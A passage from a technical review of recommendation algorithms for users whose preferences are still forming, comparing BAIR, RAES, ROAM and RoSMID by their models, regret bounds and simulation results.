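| 0.1 | 2,070 | 2,113 | 4,752 | 3,107 | 96.6% |
| 0.05 | 4,310 | 2,421 | 4,832 | 3,161 | 96.5% |
| 0.02 | 12,785 | 3,593 | 4,850 | 3,210 | 95.7% |
| 0.01 | 29,895 | 4,017 | 4,854 | 3,223 | 94.7% |
| 0.005 | 71,225 | 7,827 | 4,892 | 5,983 | 97.9% |

BAIR found the best item in every one of these runs. At b = 1, its running time barely changes between δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, where elimination takes most of the time. It nearly doubles between δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, where the sweep takes most of the time. BAIR is fastest with the timid user at δ = 0.1, but by far the slowest with that user at δ = 0.005. Track-and-Stop stops earlier than BAIR at b = 1 for the three smallest values of δ, but its accuracy there is below the required level. An early run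 of rejections can cause it to misidentify the best item.

Two other methods did worse than BAIR with the same number of recommendations. With b = 1, 20 items and δ = 0.01, recommending items uniformly at random found the best item in 47.6% of cases, and users rejected 51.6% of the recommendations. EXP3, an algorithm designed for arbitrarily changing rewards, found the best item in 73.7% of cases.

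These methods still perform poorly when the user is already experienced. Yao and colleagues started all the algorithms after the same sweep but didn't give the competitors its record of acceptances. With 20 items and δ = 0.02, Track-and-Stop's success rate fell from 95.7% to 33.7%. The user's rejections were now reliable, but only BAIR was designed to treat a single rejection as conclusive.

A perfect record suggests that BAIR waits longer than necessary, and a further experiment confirms this. For the timid user with 20 items and δ = 0.01, Yao and colleagues replaced 2K with √K in the formula for the threshold. The average fell from 29,895 recommendations to 2,251, with no loss of accuracy. Ending the sweep after K acceptances took 1,572 recommendations and gave 98.7% accuracy, just short of the required 99%. The lower bound shows that the threshold must grow with 1/δ, but how it must grow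 with K is an open question.

The simulated users so far followed the interval rule exactly. In one variation, users answered at random 10% of the time, and BAIR dropped an item only after several rejections (about twelve for 20 items and δ = 0.05). It succeeded in 97.4% of cases with 3,062 recommendations, while Track-and-Stop needed 10,097 recommendations to reach 97.0%. However, at a random rejection rate of 5%, even the best item would collect twelve rejections after about 240 offers, so requiring several rejections works only if BAIR eliminates items fairly quickly.

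### Would real listeners behave like this?

BAIR's repeated offers make sense only if the items are categories. In Wang and Putrevu's *Personalizing Recommendations for a Learning User*, a blog post for the grocery company Instacart, an "item" can even be a recommendation algorithm, with too few clicks or purchases counting as a rejection. Broad categories keep K small, but a service that knows Nora prefers jazz still has to pick the records. Narrow categories slow BAIR down. With 100 items and δ = 0.005, it needed 40,246 recommendations at b = 1, which would take more than two years at fifty a day.

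The formula √(2b · log(s·n) / n_i) can at best describe behaviour roughly, since nobody computes it before choosing a record. Yao and colleagues cite several studies of human exploration in its support. One of them, Zhang and Yu's *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, analysed 451 people who each played 20 short games with four options and fixed odds of winning. The model that best fitted their choices assumes that people track their uncertainty and place value on information, as the explorative user does. But the participants also behaved as if the odds changed about every five steps, although they had been told the odds were fixed. If Nora forgot at that rate, a terrible first jazz record would lose most of its influence within ten choices, and the long waits behind the 1/δ rate would disappear. Her good impressions would fade just as quickly, so she might never become sure enough to reject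 a genre that is only slightly worse.

The assumption that people accept what they are unsure about has mixed support. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026), Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy had 194 people learn about decks of cards on four tables by choosing which table to sample next. They usually chose the table they were less certain about, but when they knew very little about both options (about a fifth of the trials), they preferred the more familiar one. The participants earned nothing while exploring and couldn't decline an offer, so the task differs from choosing music. But if newcomers to a music service react the same way, they will reject some genres merely because they are unfamiliar. The sweep can handle these rejections because it discards nothing. Elimination is more vulnerable because it starts with the genres the user has accepted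 least often, and a single rejection is final. In their 2022 model of pairwise choices, Yao and colleagues drop the requirement for this exact interval and allow much looser exploration.

BAIR also relies on true utilities staying fixed. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) questions whether users have fully formed preferences about unfamiliar items, since using a recommender may help create them. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with comics in which the order of recommendations changed people's ratings of a genre within half an hour. If Nora's sweep lasts 80 days, some of the experience behind her rejections will be out of date by the time elimination begins. A genre she rejects at that point never comes back, even if she would have grown to like it a month later.

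## Users whose comparisons become more accurate with experience

BAIR, Yao and colleagues' method for accept-or-reject feedback, treats each genre as a separate unknown and assumes that Nora follows one exact rule. Yao and colleagues' 2022 model drops both restrictions. The service describes every item by d features and shows Nora two items at a time. It sees which one she picks, but only she finds out how much she enjoys it. What she learns from one item carries over to others with similar features.

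### What Nora knows and how she chooses

As before, φ(a) is the list of features of item a, and its true utility is μ(a) = θ·φ(a). Neither Nora nor the service knows the weights θ. Nora forms an estimate θ_t from the records she has picked so far, by any method she likes. The model only limits how wrong she can be, and the limit depends on her experience, which a matrix summarises:

X_t = X_0 + Σ φ(a_s) φ(a_s)ᵀ, summed over the items a_s she picked before round t

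X_0 stands for the music she knew before she joined. The *unfamiliarity* of an item is f_t(a) = √(φ(a)ᵀ X_t⁻¹ φ(a)), which is high if she has heard little music like it.

Suppose jazz and folk are the only two features, and Nora has heard two pure jazz records and ten pure folk records. The unfamiliarity of jazz is 1/√2, or 0.71, and that of folk is 1/√10, or 0.32. A hundred more pure folk records would lower the unfamiliarity of folk to 0.10 and leave that of jazz at 0.71. A mixed record lowers both. If she next hears a record with features 0.6 for jazz and 0.8 for folk, the unfamiliarity of jazz falls to 0.65, compared with 0.58 after another pure jazz record.

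The *estimation rule* says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Nora's error about any item a is at most

B · t^γ · g(δ) · f_t(a),

where B is a constant and g(δ) grows as δ shrinks. The *decision rule* says that she picks the item with the higher value of

θ_t·φ(a) + q·f_t(a),

which is her perceived utility plus a bonus or penalty for unfamiliarity. The weight q can be any number between −B·t^γ and B·t^γ. It can differ between the two items and change from one round to the next, so Nora may be curious on Monday and wary on Tuesday. Her choice involves no link function and no random slips: she always picks the item with the higher score.

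The *learning exponent* γ lies between 0 and 1/2, and is larger if Nora learns more slowly or reacts more strongly to unfamiliar music. Yao and colleagues give each rule its own exponent and let γ be the larger of the two. If a user fits θ by linear regression and adds the bonus of LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm, both of her limits grow only like √log t, so her γ can be taken arbitrarily close to zero.

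### Why learning fails at one half

Each record adds at most a fixed amount to Nora's total experience, so after t rounds her unfamiliarity with even the kind of music she has heard most is at least of order 1/√t. (The paper prints √t here, but the argument works only with 1/√t.) The limit on her error is then of order t^γ/√t, or t^(γ − 1/2). At γ = 1/2 this is a constant, so her estimate may never get closer to the truth. The service has no other source of information about her taste, so its loss per round may not shrink either.

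The limit does shrink for smaller values of γ, though often very slowly. The table sets the constants to 1 and assumes that Nora hears that kind of music in a fixed share of the rounds.

| γ | Limit on her error after 100,000 rounds | Increase in experience that makes the limit ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 100-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 316-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 2,154-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 100,000-fold |
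| 0.4 | 0.32 | 10-billion-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 | never |

### The vicious circle

Nora still values jazz at 1.5 and folk at 2. If the service offers her one record of each and q is zero, she picks folk, the unfamiliarity of jazz stays at 0.71, and she makes the same choice next time. Yao and colleagues call this a vicious circle. They argue that it makes the problem much harder than an ordinary bandit problem, because the service's past recommendations shape what a user knows and the user's bias can build up.

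Curiosity can eventually lead her to pick jazz. With q = 1 for both items, jazz scores 1.5 + 0.71 = 2.21 and folk scores 2 + 0.32 = 2.32, so she still picks folk. But the bonus for folk shrinks as she hears more of it, and after 14 more folk records, jazz has the higher score. If q is zero or negative, she never picks jazz over folk.

The learning exponent γ measures how fast Nora's errors shrink with experience, but she gains experience only of the items she picks. Even with γ = 0, she can therefore be wrong about jazz in every one of 100,000 duels, which makes the guarantee of a method such as RCDB vacuous. The service has to change what she hears. Since she must pick one of the two items in each duel, it can offer her two jazz records, and she will hear some jazz whatever she thinks of it.

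### A user who already knows her taste

Yao and colleagues first solve the problem for a user who knows θ exactly and always picks the better item. They assume the catalogue contains every point within distance 1 of the origin in feature space. They also set the length of θ to 1, since doubling all its weights wouldn't change any of the user's choices.

Each choice then divides the possible values of θ in two. If Nora picks a over b, θ·(φ(a) − φ(b)) is positive, so θ lies on one side of a plane through the origin. The service tracks the remaining values with the *ellipsoid method*, which comes from linear programming. It encloses them in an ellipsoid, discards the part that the choice rules out, and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.

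In the example with two features, the service starts with a disc of radius 1. Nora picks jazz over folk, so her weight for jazz is larger than her weight for folk, which rules out half of the disc. The smallest ellipse around the other half has half-axes of 0.67 and 1.15, and its area is 77% of the disc's. The area shrinks by less than half because the ellipse also includes some points that the answer ruled out. With five features, each answer reduces the volume by about 10%.

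A small volume isn't enough, however, because a very thin, flat ellipsoid has almost no volume but can still contain weights that point in very different directions, and thus very different tastes. Ideally, the service would cut across the longest axis, where uncertainty is greatest, and through the centre, which removes half of the volume. Because every cut has to pass through the origin, it usually can't do both. Yao and colleagues compromise by choosing the direction of the comparison from the plane of the two longest axes, at right angles to the line from the origin to the centre. In five dimensions, the second-longest axis then never becomes more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest, so all the axes but one shrink together. The longest can't shrink below a certain length, because the ellipsoid always contains both the origin and θ, so the ellipsoid ends up as a needle that points in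 the direction of θ.

After T comparisons, the error in the estimate of θ is at most

2√(d − 1) · exp(2/d − T/(2d²)).

With five features (d = 5), this bound falls below 0.01 after about 320 comparisons, and every further 115 comparisons make it ten times smaller. Reaching 0.01 takes about 5,500 comparisons with 20 features and about 150,000 with 100. At fifty choices a day, that is about a week for five features and more than eight years for 100. The error falls exponentially because every answer is correct. A single wrong answer can remove the true θ from the ellipsoid, and later cuts may not bring it back.

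### Waiting until her answers are accurate enough

A learning user gives wrong answers, but the two rules limit how wrong they can be. If Nora picks b over a, the true utility of a may still exceed that of b by up to

e = B · t^γ · [f_t(a) + f_t(b) + g(δ) · f_t(a − b)],

where f_t(a − b) is the unfamiliarity of the difference between their features. The first two terms allow for curiosity or caution, and the third for her errors about the items. The service can therefore still discard part of the ellipsoid if it first moves the cutting plane back by e. With high probability, the true θ stays inside.

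If the plane has moved back too far, the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining piece is as large as the old one. This happens when r, the ratio of e to half the range of utility differences that the ellipsoid still allows for this pair, is 1/d or more. Yao and colleagues build this test into an algorithm called RAES (noise-robust active ellipsoid search), which repeats steps 1 to 4 for the first T₀ rounds.

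1. Choose a pair to compare, as for the perfect user.
2. Calculate r from the items Nora has picked so far.
3. If r is at most 1/(md), for a fixed number m slightly above 1, show her the pair and cut the ellipsoid according to her answer.
4. Otherwise, leave the ellipsoid alone and show her two items that will teach her about the direction in feature space she knows least.
5. After round T₀, always recommend the item that is best for the estimated θ.

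The paper states the test in terms of α = −r and writes k for m, so the service should cut if α ≥ −1/(kd). The prose of the preprint by Yao and colleagues reverses this inequality, so the service would cut exactly when Nora's answers are too inaccurate. The inequality is correct in the algorithm listing and in the prose of the conference version.

In step 4, both items contain a large share of the least-known direction. If that is jazz, and folk is what Nora knows best, one item has the features 0.8 for jazz and 0.6 for folk, and the other has 0.8 for jazz and −0.6 for folk. Her experience of jazz grows by 0.64 whichever she picks. (This example follows the proof. The listing attaches the 0.8 to the best-known direction instead.) In a catalogue like the one above, d such rounds raise her experience in her weakest direction by at least 0.16. The service no longer depends on Nora's willingness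 to try what she underrates, which breaks the vicious circle.

A larger m would make each cut more effective, but the service would have to teach Nora for longer before the first one. With five features and m = 1.05, as in the simulations, the service cuts whenever r is at most 0.19. At that limit, a cut reduces the volume by only about 0.02%, compared with 10% for a perfect user. The test also becomes stricter as the ellipsoid shrinks. To reduce its width by a factor of ten, the service needs answers that are ten times as accurate, which takes at least the extra experience shown in the table. The service therefore learns much more slowly from a user who is still learning than from a perfect user, for whom the rate is exponential.

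### The regret and its lower limit

The regret in this model adds up the shortfalls of both items shown. In the first T₀ rounds the loss per round can be as large as a constant. Afterwards it is proportional to the square of the remaining error in θ, because a slightly wrong θ leads to an item close to the best one. Apart from constants and logarithms, Yao and colleagues bound the total by

T₀ + d⁴ · T^(1+2γ) / T₀.

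A longer first phase raises the first term and lowers the second. They are equal at T₀ = d²·T^(1/2+γ), which gives a regret of order

d² · T^(1/2+γ).

The regret grows like √T when γ = 0 and like T^0.7 when γ = 0.2. It becomes linear in T as γ approaches 1/2.

The constants are so large that, with five features, γ = 0, B = 1 and a user who learns by linear regression, the full bound stays above the greatest possible loss for about six million rounds. Nora would need about 350 years to make that many choices, so for a single listener the result describes how the difficulty grows but does not give a usable limit on her loss.

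Yao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about 0.03·(d − 1)·√T, which is of order d√T. The service can't learn θ faster than Nora, who has to learn it from noisy enjoyment. If the service's regret were lower than this bound, she could copy its recommendations and beat a known limit for bandit problems with direct rewards. The proof's worst case is a cube-shaped catalogue, but RAES requires one with a curved boundary, so strictly speaking the two bounds apply to different catalogues.

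For γ near zero, the bounds differ by a factor of d, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the feedback being yes-or-no answers with errors that aren't random. For larger γ, the upper bound also grows faster with T than the lower bound, and they left the best possible regret an open question. Cheng and colleagues say that their later lower bound shows that the exponent 1/2 + γ is the best possible, though the users in their model answer through a random link function.

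For the curved catalogues that RAES needs, the exponent can be smaller. The proof rounds T₀^(2γ) up to T^(2γ) in its last step. Without this rounding, a shorter first phase gives an exponent of 1/(2 − 2γ), but also a higher power of d. With γ = 0.2, the exponent is 0.625 instead of 0.7.

### The simulations

Yao and colleagues compared RAES with three dueling algorithms that don't allow for a user who learns.

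- *Dueling bandit gradient descent* (DBGD), the algorithm of Yue and Joachims, keeps a current favourite, compares it with a nearby item in a random direction, and moves towards that item if it wins.
- *Doubler* draws the first item of each pair from a fixed distribution and lets an ordinary bandit algorithm choose the second. It updates the distribution at intervals that grow exponentially.
- *Sparring* lets two ordinary bandit algorithms compete, one for each place in the pair.

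The catalogue was the full unit ball, and the simulated users drew the weight q at random from its permitted range in every round. Each result is an average over ten runs with the same θ.

With five features, horizons from 5,000 to 80,000 rounds and γ = 0 or 0.2, RAES had the lowest regret of the four algorithms. The paper reports regret only in graphs, on a scale from 1,000 to 20,000. The first phase lasted T₀ = 0.25·d²·√T rounds, or between about 440 and 1,770. RAES makes its cuts by showing pairs of opposite items, and in this catalogue each such round adds exactly 2 to regret. The first phase should therefore have added roughly 900 at the shortest horizon and 3,500 at the longest. Showing random items for 80,000 rounds would produce a regret of about 160,000.

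DBGD did reasonably well with users who started with an experience of 100 in every direction. It did much worse when starting experience ranged from 100 in one direction down to 1 in another, and its disadvantage was greater at γ = 0.2 than at γ = 0. Users with uneven experience give misleading answers about the music they hardly know, and DBGD cannot teach them. Yao and colleagues report that Doubler and Sparring failed because the bandit algorithm inside them assumes independent noise. With 10 and 20 features, RAES's advantage became clear only over longer horizons, so these runs lasted up to 320,000 and 1.6 million rounds, respectively.

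In another set of runs, Yao and colleagues varied the user's starting experience and γ, keeping T at 10,000 and T₀ at 1,500. Less starting experience raised the regret only slightly, and a larger γ also raised it. The researchers interpret the effect of γ as confirming the rate T^(1/2+γ). But every run had the same horizon, so the results show that regret is higher with slow learners, and they don't test how it grows with T.

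The comparison favours RAES in some respects, because the users were built to follow the model and none of the competitors was designed for such users. DBGD's guarantee also assumes utilities with a single rounded peak rather than weighted sums. However, RAES worked with a first phase almost 400 times shorter than the proof requires for γ = 0, so it seems to need far less teaching in practice than in theory.

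### What the guarantee assumes

The assumption that utility is a weighted sum of features lets Nora's experience carry over from one record to another and lets the service calculate where her answers are reliable. If she likes loud rock and quiet jazz but dislikes quiet rock and loud jazz, no weighted sum of genre and loudness describes her taste. The service would then make its cuts using an invalid margin of error, and RAES never revisits a cut. The service could add a feature for each combination of genre and loudness, but the regret bound grows with the square of the number of features.

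RAES also needs an extremely dense catalogue, because it has to find two items that differ in almost exactly the direction it is testing. In a catalogue that fills the unit ball, Nora is certain to learn something from step 4 only if every point is within about 0.05 of an item. With five features, that takes at least 2.3 million items. With ten, it takes more than five trillion, which no music service has. The algorithm may still work with a smaller catalogue, but without the guarantee. The catalogue's boundary must also be curved, or a small error in θ could switch the recommendation to a very different item.

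The service doesn't need to know Nora's exact γ, but it needs upper limits on γ and B and a lower limit on her starting experience. If the limit on γ is too high by 0.2, the first phase is about ten times too long at T = 100,000. If it is too low, the service trusts her answers too early and may rule out her true taste. The same can happen if she taps the wrong record, because the model doesn't allow for accidental choices. Nora also has to put up with the first phase, in which the service picks records to learn about her taste and she can't refuse both.

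### Asking only about items she has tried

In *Recycling History*, Sankagiri, Etesami and colleagues (2025) ask users to compare only items they have already consumed. Their system recommends one item per round and, once the user has consumed it, asks her to compare it with an earlier one. Nora would hear a jazz record and then say whether she preferred it to last week's folk record. The older item adds no regret, so the system can choose it purely for the information it provides.

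Their algorithm, ROAM (short for "regret once, ask many"), starts with a phase of random recommendations to give the user a varied history. The length of this phase is roughly proportional to d. After that, ROAM recommends the item with the highest estimated utility and asks the user to compare it with the past item that makes the answer most informative. Its regret is of order √T. In simulations, its regret was significantly lower than that of CoLSTIM, a leading algorithm for comparing two newly recommended items.

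ROAM also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features and that a user's judgement of an item has no systematic error once she has consumed it. In the model of Yao and colleagues, by contrast, hearing one record removes only part of her error about jazz. Two difficult jazz records misled Nora in the first place, although the random phase would probably play her some better ones. ROAM also needs users to answer questions, which few MovieLens members did, while RAES needs only the choices users make anyway. Neither method has been tested on real listeners, and Sankagiri and colleagues know of no study that has tested a dueling algorithm with item features on real data.

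## Errors of any form that shrink over time

RAES works only if the service can calculate how wrong Nora may be about each item, which requires a record of what she has heard. Cheng and colleagues' model does not require that record. It allows her errors to have any cause, such as ignorance, moods or a taste for novelty, and to take any form, as long as the limit on their size falls from round to round at a known rate.

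### What the model assumes

As before, Nora picks item a over item b with probability σ(μ(a) − μ(b) + c). At round t, the size of the error c is at most

M · t^(ρ−1),

where M is a constant and ρ is the imperfection rate. Within this limit, an adversary may choose c after seeing the pair on offer, knowing Nora's true utilities and everything that has happened so far.

An item a is now a point in feature space, and the catalogue contains every point that lies between two of its items. The true utility must be *strongly concave*, but it need not be a weighted sum of features. Strong concavity means that the utility has a single peak and that an item at distance x from the peak has a utility below the maximum by at least a constant times x². Such a function can describe Nora's preference for a medium tempo, which no weighted sum can, but it can't describe a love of both loud rock and quiet jazz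 but nothing in between. Cheng and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that economists use such functions to model diminishing returns and risk aversion.

### Why shifting a utility is weaker than reversing a choice

RCDB and similar methods guard against an adversary who reverses recorded choices. A reversal always changes the answer, even in a duel between Nora's favourite record and one she can't stand, whereas a utility error of any finite size only changes the odds under a logistic link. If M = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the limit on the error at round 10,000 is 0.01, which changes the outcome of at most one duel in 400.

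Under the shrinking limit, an adversary who makes no errors early on also gains no extra power later. By contrast, an adversary with a budget of 316 reversals over 100,000 rounds could make all of them in the final week.

A saboteur can imitate any sequence of utility errors with a limited number of reversals. A guarantee against reversals therefore also covers utility errors, apart from chance variation, but a guarantee against utility errors doesn't cover reversals. In the first version of their paper, from May 2024, Cheng and colleagues call the two kinds of corruption "not comparable", although they are comparable in this one direction.

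### Does it help to know that the user improves?

A service that knows ρ knows how far to trust each answer, and it needn't fear a late attack. It should therefore be able to do better than a service that expects an adversary with free timing. Cheng and colleagues set out to test this, and their main theorem suggests otherwise. For some users with shrinking errors, every algorithm has a regret of at least order

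d · max(√T, T^ρ),

even if it knows ρ. Earlier work had found limits of the same order for adversaries who have a total budget of T^ρ and can spend it whenever they like.

The √T term comes from ordinary noise, which causes this much regret even without errors. Shrinking errors therefore don't change the order of the regret when ρ is at most 0.5, but they dominate it when ρ is larger.

In the first version, Cheng and colleagues answered "No" to the question of whether shrinking errors are easier to learn from than errors with free timing. In the published version, they write only that the theorem "hints" at this answer, because the earlier limits apply to a finite list of items or to utilities that are weighted sums. For strongly concave utilities, they leave open whether any method can reach the same rate against errors with free timing. If none can, knowing that the user improves does help.

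The evidence is stronger for linear utilities, which are weighted sums. Cheng and colleagues prove the same lower bound for them, and RCDB, which allows errors at any time, has regret of order d√T + dC. When C is of order T^ρ, this regret grows with the same power of T as the lower bound. In the worst case, a service with linear utilities therefore can't improve that power by knowing when the errors occur.

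### A small error that never goes away

The proof's hard case repeats the same error in every round. The error is small enough to be allowed in the last round, when the limit is tightest, even though larger errors are allowed earlier.

Cheng and colleagues first make the service's task easier by letting it see a noisy report of how much Nora enjoyed each item. Suppose there is only one feature, which runs from −τ for pure folk to τ for pure jazz. Nora's true utility is

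μ(a) = θa − ½a²,

where θ is τ if she prefers jazz and −τ if she prefers folk. Her best item is a = θ. Now let her misjudge every item by c = −θa. The error cancels the first term exactly, so her reports reflect only −½a² and the noise. They look the same whichever genre she prefers, and no number of reports can tell the service which it is.

The error never exceeds τ², so setting τ² = M·T^(ρ−1) keeps it within the limit in every round. With M = 1, T = 100,000 and ρ = 0.75, τ is 0.24 and the error is at most 0.056. The adversary doesn't need the larger errors that the limit allows in earlier rounds, such as 1 in the first round and 0.32 in the hundredth.

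If both tastes are equally likely, the service can do no better than play the mixture in the middle, a = 0, which loses ½τ² = 0.028 per round. Over 100,000 rounds the loss is about 2,800, or half of T^ρ. This total is large because the loss recurs every round, but Nora misses very little each evening. In the earlier example, playing her folk instead of jazz lost 1 per round, about 36 times as much.

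Cheng and colleagues extend the result to duels with the linear link function σ(x) = (1 + x)/2. In a duel, Nora's error has to cancel the effect of her taste on the difference between two items. This is at most twice the effect on a single item, so only the constant in the result changes.

### What the hard case requires

With d features, each weight in θ is τ or −τ, and the paper's lower bound for direct reports is M·d·T^ρ/4. The proof has three conditions:

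- ρ must be at least 0.5, since below that the noise costs more than the errors.
- The number of features can be at most T^(1−ρ)/M, because the length of θ, which is τ√d, may not exceed 1.
- The catalogue may extend no further than τ in any feature, or the error needed to hide Nora's taste would exceed the limit.

The table shows what the last two conditions mean for M = 1 and T = 100,000.

| ρ | Limit on the error in the last round | Reach of the catalogue in each feature (τ) | Maximum number of features |
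|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 316 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 3 |

The catalogue covers a narrower range as T grows, but a real catalogue doesn't get narrower because a subscriber stays longer. Suppose instead that the feature runs from −1 to 1, with ρ = 0.75 and the same weak taste, θ = ±0.24. To hide her opinion of pure jazz, Nora would need an error of 0.24, which exceeds the limit from round 317 onwards. Her reports on the extremes would then reveal her taste.

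If the service knows that her utility has this form, it can test extreme items in about √T of the rounds and estimate θ to within roughly the current limit on her errors. The loss per round from a wrong estimate is proportional to the square of the mistake, so with a fixed number of features the total loss is of order √T + T^(2ρ−1). For ρ = 0.75 and T = 100,000, both terms are about 316, far below T^ρ, which is about 5,623. The users in the proof are therefore not hard to serve from a fixed catalogue.

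The rate T^ρ still holds in a fixed catalogue if the service doesn't know the shape of the utility. Two strongly concave utilities can agree everywhere except in a region of width about τ around their peaks, differ there by about τ², and still have their best items about τ apart. Testing items outside that region can't distinguish the two utilities, and inside it an error of about τ² hides the difference.

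For linear utilities, the proof uses a fixed catalogue in which every feature ranges from −1 to 1, and makes Nora's preferences weak instead. Each of her preference weights has size M·T^(ρ−1), which is small enough for her error to mask it.

In all these cases, the proof first fixes the number of rounds and then chooses a user whose preferences are just weak enough to stay hidden for that long, so it doesn't show that the regret for any particular listener keeps growing like T^ρ. If Nora chooses among a few genres and her favourite leads by a fixed gap, the limit on her errors eventually falls below half that gap. A service that discards her earlier answers can then use an ordinary dueling algorithm, whose regret grows only like log T. But if two genres are nearly tied for her favourite, the worst case can last as long as she subscribes. With M = 1.5 and ρ = 0.75, the limit falls below half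 the gap after 81 rounds for a gap of 1, but after 810,000 rounds for a gap of 0.1, which is 44 years at fifty choices a day.

The proof supports the factor d less well than the power of T. It considers one feature at a time, with an error that cancels only that feature's effect. It then adds up the losses from all d features, but this would require the same user to hide all of them in the same answer, which takes errors up to d times as large. Keeping the errors within the limit would require each feature to have a smaller effect, and the total loss would then be of order T^ρ, without the factor d. The argument for linear utilities has the same gap.

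### How RoSMID works

Cheng and colleagues call their algorithm RoSMID, for robustified stochastic mirror descent for imperfect dueling. Like DBGD, it improves a current favourite by comparing it with nearby items. It estimates only the direction in which utility increases, not the utility function itself.

The service needs a *barrier*, a smooth function that is finite inside the catalogue and grows without limit towards the edge. It also sets a learning rate, which controls how far one answer can move the favourite:

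η = √(log T) / (d · T^max(1/2, ρ))

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Start with the item a₁ at which the barrier is lowest.
2. In each round, add to the barrier a penalty for distance from all the favourites so far, in proportion to η, and a small fixed penalty for distance from the origin. Call the sum Ψ_t, and let H_t be the matrix of its second derivatives at the current favourite a_t, which measures how sharply Ψ_t curves there.
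3. Draw a random direction v_t of length 1.
4. Show Nora the favourite a_t and the trial item a_t + H_t^(−1/2)·v_t.
5. Turn her answer into an estimate of the slope. If she chooses the favourite, set G_t = d·H_t^(1/2)·v_t, and if she chooses the trial item, set G_t = 0.
6. Move to the new favourite a_(t+1) that satisfies ∇Ψ_t(a_(t+1)) = ∇Ψ_t(a_t) − η·G_t, where ∇ stands for the slope in every direction.

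(The printed listing sets G_t to the non-zero value when the trial item wins, given the paper's definition of a duel's outcome. The favourite would then move away from better items. The version here follows the proof.)

A single answer gives little information about the slope, because the direction was random. But if Nora rejects trial items more often when they contain more folk, G_t points towards folk on average, and step 6 moves the favourite away from folk. The barrier keeps the favourite inside the catalogue, because Ψ_t is so steep near the edge that a push of the same strength moves the favourite less there.

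As the penalties in step 2 accumulate, Ψ_t curves more sharply and the trial items move closer to the favourite. Exploring then does less harm, since the two items are soon nearly equally good. But they also become harder to tell apart, so step 5 has to multiply each answer by a larger factor, which magnifies Nora's errors too. An error that would have done little harm at the start can therefore mislead the algorithm later.

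RoSMID counters this by learning more slowly. Up to ρ = 0.5, it uses the same learning rate as an earlier algorithm by Kumagai, which doesn't allow for errors. At T = 100,000, the rate is 18 times lower for ρ = 0.75 and 100 times lower for ρ = 0.9. Each answer then moves the favourite less, so errors have less influence. The penalties also build up more slowly, which keeps the trial items further from the favourite, where differences in true utility are larger relative to Nora's errors.

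RoSMID's computing time per round grows with d³, where d is the number of features, and doesn't depend on the number of items. Cheng and colleagues put RCDB's time per round at K²d² for K items, because it searches all pairs. With five features and 1,000 items, d³ is 125 and K²d² is 25 million. However, RoSMID needs a catalogue dense enough to have an item close to any point it tests.

### Two sources of loss

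The analysis splits the regret into the loss that would occur even if every answer reflected true utility, apart from noise, and the loss that Nora's errors add:

R(T) ≤ constant · log T/η + 8d²·η·T + constant + 2 · E[Σ bias_t · (a_t − a\*)]

The first three terms are the *regret of decision*. A low learning rate raises the first term, because the favourite takes longer to reach the best item, and lowers the second, which comes from noise. With RoSMID's rate and ρ = 0.75, the first term grows like T^0.75 and the second like T^0.25. The first term remains in the guarantee even if Nora makes no errors.

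The last term is the *feedback error*. Here bias_t is the amount by which Nora's error distorts the average slope estimate, and a\* is essentially the best item. The size of the bias is at most of order

d · √(1 + ηt) · |c_t|,

where the square root reflects the growing magnification in step 5. The harm also depends on how far the favourite is from the best item. Strong concavity links this distance to the loss, because an item with a small shortfall must be close to the peak, within a constant times the square root of the shortfall.

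The bound on the regret therefore depends on the regret itself. Cheng and colleagues start from a crude bound and use this dependence to tighten it repeatedly. Suppose they already know that the regret is at most of order T^x.

1. The shortfalls then add up to at most T^x, so their square roots add up to at most T^((1+x)/2).
2. In the feedback error, each square root has a factor of √(ηt)·t^(ρ−1). Leaving out d and logarithms, this is at most T^(ρ/2 − 1/2) by the last round.
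3. The product is T^((x+ρ)/2), which is the new bound.

Each pass halves the distance between the exponent and ρ. For ρ = 0.75, starting from the trivial bound x = 1, the exponent falls to 0.875, 0.813 and 0.781, and approaches 0.75. At T = 100,000, without constants, the bound drops from 100,000 to about 23,700, 11,500 and 8,100, towards 5,623. The difficult part of the proof is to show that the constant doesn't grow from one pass to the next. (The lemma for this step omits a factor of √T in print, but the induction that follows uses the correct exponent.)

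For large T, the regret is at most of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), up to logarithmic factors, for every strongly concave utility and every pattern of errors within the shrinking limit. This upper bound grows with the same power of T as the lower bound. The analysis uses the shrinking limit only in its last stage, to bound the late errors. The split into two sources of loss holds for any corruption, and Cheng and colleagues also use it to study a service that doesn't know ρ.

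### The simulation with a known rate

To check the theorem, Cheng and colleagues simulated a user with five features over 100,000 rounds. The catalogue was a ball of radius 10, and the link function was logistic. The utility was θ·a − ½|a|², with θ drawn at random from the ball's surface, so the best item was a = θ, with a utility of 50. They tested values of ρ from 0.5 to 1, gave RoSMID the correct value each time, and averaged five runs with different random seeds for each value.

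On a graph with logarithmic axes, a regret of order T^ρ appears as a straight line with slope ρ. The fitted slopes were below ρ for every tested value of ρ under 1, as expected from the upper bound.

The fit uses only the last 1% of the rounds, so the slope is the current loss per round divided by the average loss per round so far. A slope of 0.7, for example, means that RoSMID's loss per round at the end was 70% of its average. This shows that its recommendations were still improving, but it is weak evidence about how total loss grows over longer horizons. Runs with several values of T would test the exponent more directly.

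The theorem is also uninformative about regret at this scale because its constants grow with the inverse of the link function's smallest slope. Utilities in this catalogue range from −150 to 50, and at a difference of 200 the logistic curve has a slope of about 10^−87. The simulation therefore suggests that RoSMID performs far better than the theorem guarantees, at least against the simulated errors. It can't confirm the lower bound, because that bound concerns the worst error an adversary could choose.

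### From the imperfection rate to the learning exponent

The model of Yao and colleagues limits Nora's error by her experience, while the imperfection rate limits it by the number of rounds. The two agree if her experience grows evenly in all directions. The limit on her error then falls like t^(γ−1/2) for every item. Setting this equal to t^(ρ−1) gives

ρ = 1/2 + γ.

A user with γ = 0.2 then has ρ = 0.7, and the regret bounds for RAES and RoSMID both grow like T^0.7. As γ rises from 0 to 1/2, ρ rises from 1/2 to 1.

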